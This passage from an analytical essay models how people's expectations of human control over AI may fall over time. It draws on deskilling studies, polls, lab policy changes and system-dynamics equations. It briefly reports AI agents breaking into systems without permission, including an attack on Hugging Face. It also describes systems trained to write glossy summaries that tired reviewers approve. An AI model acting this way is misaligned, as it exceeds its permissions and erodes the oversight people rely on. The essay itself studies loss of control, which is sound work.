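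Control also requires people who can do the work, or at least recognise bad work. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected growths on screen during the examination.

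Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *The enrichment paradox* cites this study as showing a 21 per cent decline, which is the same difference expressed as a share of the original rate.

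All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is worrying if AI caused it. But the study was observational, and something else may have caused the difference. It remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors were also busier in the later period, which included 1,382 colonoscopies, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier period.

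The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a higher rate than without AI in the same months but lower than before AI was introduced. Lost skill could explain this if it outweighed the software's help, but so could tiredness or patients having fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

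In the floating-goal equations, deskilling lengthens the correction time, because people take longer to restore performance once they notice that it has slipped. The same could happen if a profession stops training beginners. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent after early 2025. The company tripled in size within a year, so its technical hiring still grew overall. It can also recruit experienced engineers trained elsewhere, which an entire industry can't do for long.

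Employers can respond when junior staff learn less because AI does some of their work. *Working with AI*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, is based on interviews with 58 of the company's customers. A Japanese summary of the report by HeadTopics describes a law firm where junior lawyers learned less from drafting once AI wrote the first drafts of some documents. The firm paired them with senior colleagues to correct the AI's drafts together. Whether this teaches as much as drafting from scratch is unknown.

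### Have people come to want less control?

Repeated surveys have mostly asked about attitudes related to expectations of human control over AI, not the expectations themselves. The closest is from the Pew Research Center, which asked American adults in 2024 and 2025 whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The share who said yes rose from 55 to 61 per cent, more than sampling error would explain with about 5,000 people in each survey.

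Someone who wants more control is reporting a gap between the control they have and the control they think they should have. The rise could mean that people had begun to demand more, or demanded as much as before but felt they had less. Either would count against the idea that expectations had already fallen as fast as control. But it doesn't rule out a floating goal, because the gap also widens before settling when a goal lags behind performance. We can't tell from two surveys a year apart which stage people are in.

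In its longest series on AI, Pew asks people whether they are more excited or more concerned about its growing use in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then jumped to 52 per cent in 2023. It stayed close to that for two years while AI became far more capable and common. People may have been getting used to AI, or they may have formed a settled opinion. We also can't infer from their opinion of AI in general which decisions they want humans to make.

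Support for careful management of AI may have fallen slightly in the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys. In 2017, 88 per cent of respondents agreed that robots and AI require careful management. In 2024, 84 per cent agreed that AI in the workplace requires careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The second question is narrower, which alone could explain the four-point difference. In the American AIMS survey, run by the Sentience Institute, people became more opposed to building sentient AI between 2021 and 2023, but someone could oppose building it and still be willing to let software decide their insurance claim.

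None of these questions directly measures how much human control people think there should be, such as what share of decisions to refuse benefit claims a person should make or be able to reverse. The survey evidence is therefore compatible with expectations that have risen, held steady or begun to fall slowly, but it shows no sign of a collapse.

### Rules that the laboratories changed

AI companies also write down some of their standards, which makes changes easier to date. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid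 slowing development* (2026).

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

That summer several companies' agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter. In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe pauses that followed, and the Associated Press reported another in September. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary)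 describes Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

| 2026 | Company | Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause regardless of competitors | Lowered the standard |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer | Corrective action |
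| August | Anthropic | Halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Corrective action |
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promised to embed outside evaluators | Raised the standard |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards | Corrective action |

The February change only partly fits the floating-goal model, in which a goal falls gradually because people have missed it. Anthropic changed its rule openly and all at once, because of the disadvantages it expected from a pause. The change more closely resembles the project team that relaxes its quality standard to meet a deadline, because safety was competing with another goal. It also resembles the American deficit targets, since the people under pressure to meet the standard could rewrite it.

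Whether the change was a legitimate revision or erosion depends on whether a pause by one company would make everyone less safe. Anthropic's argument that it would is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in not pausing, and the argument would be difficult to test without a pause.

The promise to pause if others do ties each company's caution to its rivals', so the companies have no fixed standard, like the hospitals that compare their waiting times only with one another. If the companies all move together, the standard can rise quickly after a shock, as it did in September, but it can fall just as easily. An external standard would have to come from a body such as a legislature. President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by calling fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejecting new rules.

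The events after the incidents also fit the model only in part. It predicts corrective action when a gap suddenly widens, as happened with the pauses. It doesn't predict that companies will adopt a stricter standard just after their control has failed. Without outside influence, the goal should have begun to fall towards the poorer performance. The pledges of outside evaluators therefore suggest that something else influenced the companies, perhaps fear of a worse incident, public anger or the prospect of regulation. They are evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which the goal depends only on recent performance.

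These promises are not yet evidence that the higher standard will last, because companies can make a promise in a week and take years to abandon it. METR's report on Anthropic gives an early idea of what outside scrutiny can achieve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful, though it was separate from the embedding plan. The evaluators saw a great deal, much more than the public did. If people outside come to regard heavy redaction as normal, the standard for scrutiny could fall even if the evaluators keep their access.

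Anthropic's revised policy, which contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, has already faced a test of this kind. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* records that, after METR's report in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different months and measure different things. The first compares the speed of research with and without AI, and the second compares how fast models are improving with how fast they improved in earlier years.

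McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. If the company accepts that it has crossed the threshold and does what the policy then requires, a written standard will have held under considerable pressure. If it decides that the threshold should mean something stricter, it may have good reasons, but it will be changing the definition just when the old one has become burdensome to follow.

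## How fast could expectations of human control fall?

Suppose people's control over some function, such as deciding insurance claims, halved every year. If their expectations adjusted as fast as the standard at the London lending centre, within a year and a half they would think half the original amount of control was right. With an adjustment time of ten years, that would take eight and a half years. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because no study appears to have estimated how fast expectations of human control adjust. The calculations below are original and show what would follow from assumed values, so they are not forecasts.

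S is now the percentage of one function's decisions that people control, and G is the percentage they think they should control. Both start at 100.

### When control falls whatever people expect

In the simplest case, people's expectations have no effect on the takeover, and control halves every year:

S = 100·e^(−at), with a = 0.693 a year.

Expectations follow the usual equation for a floating goal, dG/dt = (S − G)/τ_G. To solve it, first try an expectation that shrinks at the same rate as control, C·e^(−at). This satisfies the equation if C is 100/(1 − aτ_G), but then expectations don't start at 100. A second term that fades at the rate 1/τ_G can make up the difference, because that is how expectations would fade if control were zero. Together the two terms give

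G = 100·[e^(−at) − aτ_G·e^(−t/τ_G)]/(1 − aτ_G).

(If aτ_G is exactly 1, this formula breaks down and G = 100·(1 + at)·e^(−at).)

After a few years, the exponential that shrinks faster is almost gone. If aτ_G is below 1, the remaining term shrinks at the same rate as control, so expectations do too. If aτ_G is above 1, the other term remains, and expectations fall at their own rate, 1/τ_G. In the long run, then, the slower process sets the rate at which expectations fall. They can't fall below control, because they only ever move toward it, and they can't fall faster than people adjust.

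The dividing line is an adjustment time of about 17 months if control halves every year, and a little over seven years if it halves every five years. The same people could therefore keep up with a slow takeover but lag far behind a fast one.

| Time | Control | Expectation, τ_G = 19 weeks | Expectation, τ_G = 2 years | Expectation, τ_G = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
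| 1 year | 50 | 65 | 88 | 97 |
| 2 years | 25 | 33 | 67 | 91 |
| 5 years | 3 | 4 | 21 | 70 |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 43 |

With an adjustment time of 19 weeks, expectations are soon about a third higher than actual control, and both halve every year. Making people adjust faster would change little, because the speed of the takeover already determines how fast expectations fall. With an adjustment time of ten years, people still think after a decade that they should control 43 decisions in 100, though they control almost none.

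### How much people would object

The gap between expectation and control first widens and then closes. With an adjustment time of 19 weeks, it peaks at about 16 points after 8 months, when people control 63 decisions in 100 and think they should control 79. With an adjustment time of 2 years, it peaks at about 43 points after 20 months, and with 10 years, at 72 points after three and a quarter years.

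The gap can also be added up over time. A gap of 10 points that lasts three years, for example, comes to 30 point-years. Rearranging the goal equation gives

G − S = −τ_G·dG/dt,

so the gap at any moment is the adjustment time multiplied by how fast expectations are falling. Over the whole period, the gap therefore adds up to the adjustment time multiplied by the total fall in expectations. If expectations fall from 100 to zero, that is about 36 point-years for an adjustment time of 19 weeks, 200 for 2 years and 1,000 for 10 years.

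If people complain, strike or vote in proportion to the gap between the control they expect and the control they have, those whose expectations adjust over 19 weeks will object less than a twentieth as much in total as those whose expectations adjust over 10 years. Both groups lose the same amount of control, but the loss seems wrong to the first group for less time.

The speed of the takeover doesn't affect this total. If control halved every five years and people adjusted over two, the gap would peak at only 17 points instead of 43, but it would last longer and still add up to 200 point-years. But people may not object in proportion to the total. If a union won't call a strike or a parliament won't take up a bill until the gap reaches 30 points, only the fast takeover would provoke a response. A slow takeover gives institutions more time to adapt, but people may use less of that time to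 resist.

When a gap closes because expectations have fallen, it is easy to mistake for a solved problem. After five years in the first scenario, people who adjust over 19 weeks are only one point short of what they think is right, but 97 points short of where they began. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* avoids this mistake by using a frozen baseline. It compares what people can secure with what they could have achieved at the outset without an AI adviser, judged by the values they held then. The paper acknowledges, as a drawback, that the comparison continues forever while people's unaided ability declines from disuse. After enough years, nobody may be able to do what the baseline assumes.

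### When people push back

So far objecting has had no effect, but in the two-loop model from earlier, the gap between expected and actual control leads to corrective action, such as passing laws or training more reviewers. Suppose the takeover removes 20 points of control a year and people correct the gap with a time constant of 3 years. Without correction, control would be gone in five years.

| Goal adjustment time | Long-run fall per year | Lasting gap | Control after 5 years | Control reaches zero |
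|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 weeks | 17.8 | 6.5 | 10 | after 5.6 years |
| 2 years | 12 | 24 | 31 | after 7.5 years |
| 10 years | 4.6 | 46 | 45 | after 14 years |
| Fixed expectation | 0 | 60 | 51 | never; settles at 40 |

Expectations now both follow the takeover and affect it. People's corrective action delays the complete loss of control by about seven months in total if they adjust their expectations over 19 weeks, and by nine years if they adjust them over ten years.

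Even people whose expectations never fall lose 60 points of control, which is the pressure multiplied by the correction time.

The linear model fails as control approaches zero, because it would eventually give people control of a negative share of decisions. The pressure should also ease before then, since there is less left to take over and the last decisions to go are probably the ones people guard most closely. If the takeover instead removes 20 per cent a year of the remaining control, neither control nor expectations reach zero. In the long run, both fall by about 10 per cent a year if people adjust over two years, and by about 3 per cent a year if they adjust over ten.

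When the gap is 46 points, people in the model win back more than 15 points of control a year. Few legislatures or professions could manage that. If correction is capped, as in Barlas and Yasarcan's model, people who adjust slowly would keep less of their control than the table suggests.

### People who never knew anything else

Average expectations can fall even if no individual changes their mind. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation arrived, so its baseline was lower. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

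Suppose a fraction 1/L of a population leaves each year, where L is the replacement time, and newcomers take the present level of control as normal. Each newcomer replaces someone who on average expected G, so turnover moves the average toward S at the rate (S − G)/L. Individuals who change their minds move it at (S − G)/τ_G. The two rates add up:

dG/dt = (1/τ_G + 1/L)·(S − G).

If a country's adults are replaced over 40 years, this turnover shortens an adjustment time of 10 years to 8 and hardly affects one of 2 years. If nobody changes their mind, the average expectation changes only through turnover, with an adjustment time of 40 years. In that case, if control halved every year, the average expectation would fall from 100 to 81 after ten years and 63 after twenty.

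Workplaces turn over faster. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, the average expectation drops to 50 after five years without anyone changing their mind. Growth has the same effect, because recruits dilute the old standard even when nobody leaves. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and at that rate hiring alone would give the average expectation an adjustment time of about eleven months. This assumes that recruits arrive without expectations, which is unlikely if they have spent ten years at a company that checks everything.

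The equation also assumes that people leave at random, but older people usually leave first, and they have the highest expectations. If everyone stayed for exactly 40 years, nobody who remembered full control would remain after year 40, whereas the equation would still put the average expectation at 38.

*A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes two kinds of forgetting, which correspond roughly to the two terms. In generational amnesia, younger and older people perceive change differently. In personal amnesia, people's own sense of how things have changed doesn't match what happened. The paper also gives an example of an official standard that shifted. In 2012 a British conservation agency based its restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, on the previous ten years of data, which left out two centuries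 of decline. Choosing recent data lowered the standard without anyone having to argue for a lower one.

The evidence for shifting baselines is broad but rather shallow. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive the environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear difference. The difference was sometimes very large. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers regarded over 80 per cent fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

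Every study surveyed people at a single point in time, so none could follow a baseline as it fell. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result, regardless of its size or statistical significance, and could not estimate a typical rate of decline. Many of the measures recorded whether people had noticed a change, but a young farmer who hasn't noticed that the rains have become less reliable may still want reliable rain. The review therefore supports the idea that newcomers start with a different picture of what is normal, but it gives no value for L and little evidence about what people demand.

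Young Americans are currently more worried about AI than older ones, which we would not expect if they already took its present role as normal. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 65 per cent of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Sixty-two per cent of all adults, and 67 per cent of those under 50, saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

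But people who are 25 today grew up when software made far fewer decisions. Researchers can't properly test generational replacement until today's children grow up, in another decade or so.

Newcomers to a product arrive much sooner. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped, by default, asking Claude Code users on several plans to approve each action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A classifier now screens the agent's actions instead. Someone who starts using Claude Code now may never have approved actions one by one, and so may have no memory of doing so to compare with.

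### A rough adjustment time from driverless cars

Polls in San Francisco come close to measuring how fast these expectations can fall. Driverless taxis there now do a job that people used to control completely. Total opposition to them among residents fell from 51 per cent in September 2023 to 29 per cent in July 2025, according to polling by GrowSF, a local advocacy group (*Autonomous Vehicle Support*, 2025).

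If opposition were falling exponentially towards zero, this drop over 22 months would imply a time constant of a little over three years. If some people will never accept driverless cars, the others must have adjusted faster. In a later San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 18 per cent had a negative view, 42 per cent a positive one and 39 per cent mixed feelings. If opposition levels off at that 18 per cent, the time constant is about 20 months.

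These figures are crude. They rest on two polls by a group with a point of view, and the floor comes from a different question asked by someone else. The taxi service was also growing between the polls, so residents were adjusting to a practice that was still changing, and their true adjustment time may be shorter. And a fall in the share of opponents isn't quite the same as a fall in the level of control people demand. Someone who accepts driverless taxis may insist even more on a remote operator who can stop them.

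Much of the change may have been legitimate revision. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30 per cent said the cars were safer than human drivers, which bears on what the goal should be. Another 12 per cent said driverless cars were the way of the future, which sounds more like getting used to them.

Elsewhere in the country, expectations have barely changed. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of American adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. Of the few who had taken a ride, 40 per cent would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Some of that difference must arise because people who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to ride in them. But we would also expect a difference if people adjust to the level of control they experience themselves,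 whatever the national average is.

### One number for many kinds of control

Control over AI varies greatly between functions and is hard to observe, but the scenarios treat it as a single quantity that everyone can see. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study in which Anthropic found agents concentrated in software development. In most other occupations, people have lost little control, so expectations have had little decline to follow. That could change quickly, since Anthropic believes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could already handle more autonomy than users give them.

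The control users exercise varies even within one product. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 3 per cent of its requests for permission to carry out individual actions, but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. By June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line version had created standing rules that let certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. If the share of users without such rules shrank exponentially, starting at that rate, its time constant would be about a year, somewhat shorter than in the scenario where control halves every year. Many users may only have moved their control from commands to plans, but an average over both would suggest that they were giving it up altogether.

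Averages can also mislead in the other direction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape the future. It describes how people can lose that capacity through many local delegations, each often rational. An insurer may have good reasons to automate its claims, and a bank may have good reasons to automate its loans, and customers may be content with both. Hardly anyone has an expectation about how much control people should keep over all such institutions together, so people could lose control at that scale without feeling any gap between the control they expect and the control they have.

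Prosperity could also hide the loss of control. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer through investments or government payments while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions. A household whose income is rising has little reason to check whether people or AI set prices and approve loans.

The model can include this difficulty as a delay in perception. Suppose people learn of changes in control with a lag of two years and then adjust their expectations over another two. Expectations still fall from 100 to zero, and the gap that people perceive still adds up to 200 point-years, because expectations now follow perceived control as they followed actual control before. But the actual gap adds up to 400 point-years, so half of it produces no pressure to object. The pressure that does arise comes later, when fewer people may still be able to do the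 work.

### Laws, accidents and lost skills

A law can keep a standard fixed while people's expectations fall. The European Union's data protection regulation, for example, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the model, such a law is the external standard E, and its weight w depends on how much people base their own demands on it.

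With the pressure and correction time used above, an external standard of 100 with full weight stops the fall in control at 40. If its weight is 0.6 or less, control still falls to zero, though more slowly than without the standard. A law that people merely know about might therefore do little unless it also reduces the pressure, such as by making unreviewed decisions expensive. Democracies could probably find support for such laws. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The question didn't include a level of control, so people could keep agreeing with it while the level they had in mind fell.

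Accidents can suddenly raise expectations, which a floating goal never does by itself. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Two months later, Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that 73 per cent of American drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63 per cent. The crash is the obvious candidate for the cause of the increase, though the two figures can't prove it.

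Suppose an accident raises expectations of human control by 10 points. In the model with corrective action, people respond to the wider gap by regaining some control, but their expectations sink again as they get used to the new situation. The accident delays the whole decline by four months if people adjust over two years, and by 20 months if they adjust over ten. Similar accidents would have to recur at those intervals to halt the decline entirely. San Francisco's recent history fits a fading effect. In October 2023, a month after the first of GrowSF's polls, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a street, and California suspended the company's permits. By 2025, opposition to driverless cars was far below its level before that accident.

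Lost skills have the opposite effect because they lengthen the correction time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that AI agents could keep beginners learning by giving them templates and then withdrawing this help as they improve.

Estimates of how fast skills fade are too uncertain to put into the model with confidence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year and that disuse costs another 9 per cent. It supports the first figure partly with a finding that people who rely on AI lose 10 to 15 per cent of their skill a month. Losing 10 per cent a month means losing about 72 per cent a year, so either that finding doesn't apply to institutions or the assumed rate is far too low. The paper tests rates only up to 15 per cent a year, which leaves out most of the range its own evidence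 implies.

Weaker oversight may also increase the pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this could happen through training. A tired reviewer approves plans that merely read well. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, they will train the next system to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. In the scenarios above, the pressure stays at 20 points a year regardless of how much control is left. With this feedback, it would grow as control shrank, until little control remained.

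### Which assumption matters most?

The next table starts from the case with a takeover pressure of 20 points a year, a correction time of 3 years, a goal adjustment time of 2 years and no external standard. Each row changes one of these.

| Change | Expectation after 5 years | Control after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 31 |
| Adjustment time of 19 weeks | 17 | 10 |
| Adjustment time of 10 years | 86 | 45 |
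| Pressure of 10 points a year | 77 | 65 |
| Pressure of 25 points a year | 43 | 13 |
| Correction time of 1.5 years | 64 | 47 |
| Correction time of 6 years | 47 | 18 |
| Half the weight on a fixed standard of 100 | 80 | 42 |

Expectations depend most on the adjustment time, and end up anywhere from 17 to 86 as it varies. The adjustment time has less effect on control itself, which depends most on the pressure. Anyone forecasting what people will find acceptable in five years should therefore try to measure the adjustment time, but efforts to keep people in control should start with the pressure.

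The adjustment time has such a large effect partly because we know so little about it. The longest value in the table is about 27 times the shortest, while the other assumptions vary by a factor of four at most. Doubling the adjustment time from two years to four would raise the expectation after five years from 54 to 71. Doubling the pressure would eliminate control in less than three and a half years. The rough San Francisco figures come from two polls about taxis, so they are weak evidence about other functions. If they did hold for those functions, the expectation after five years would be between 49 and 66.

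Over several decades, the adjustment time drops out of the answer, as it did in the general formula. The answer then depends on the weight of the external standard, the pressure and the correction time, and nobody has measured any of these for human control over AI.
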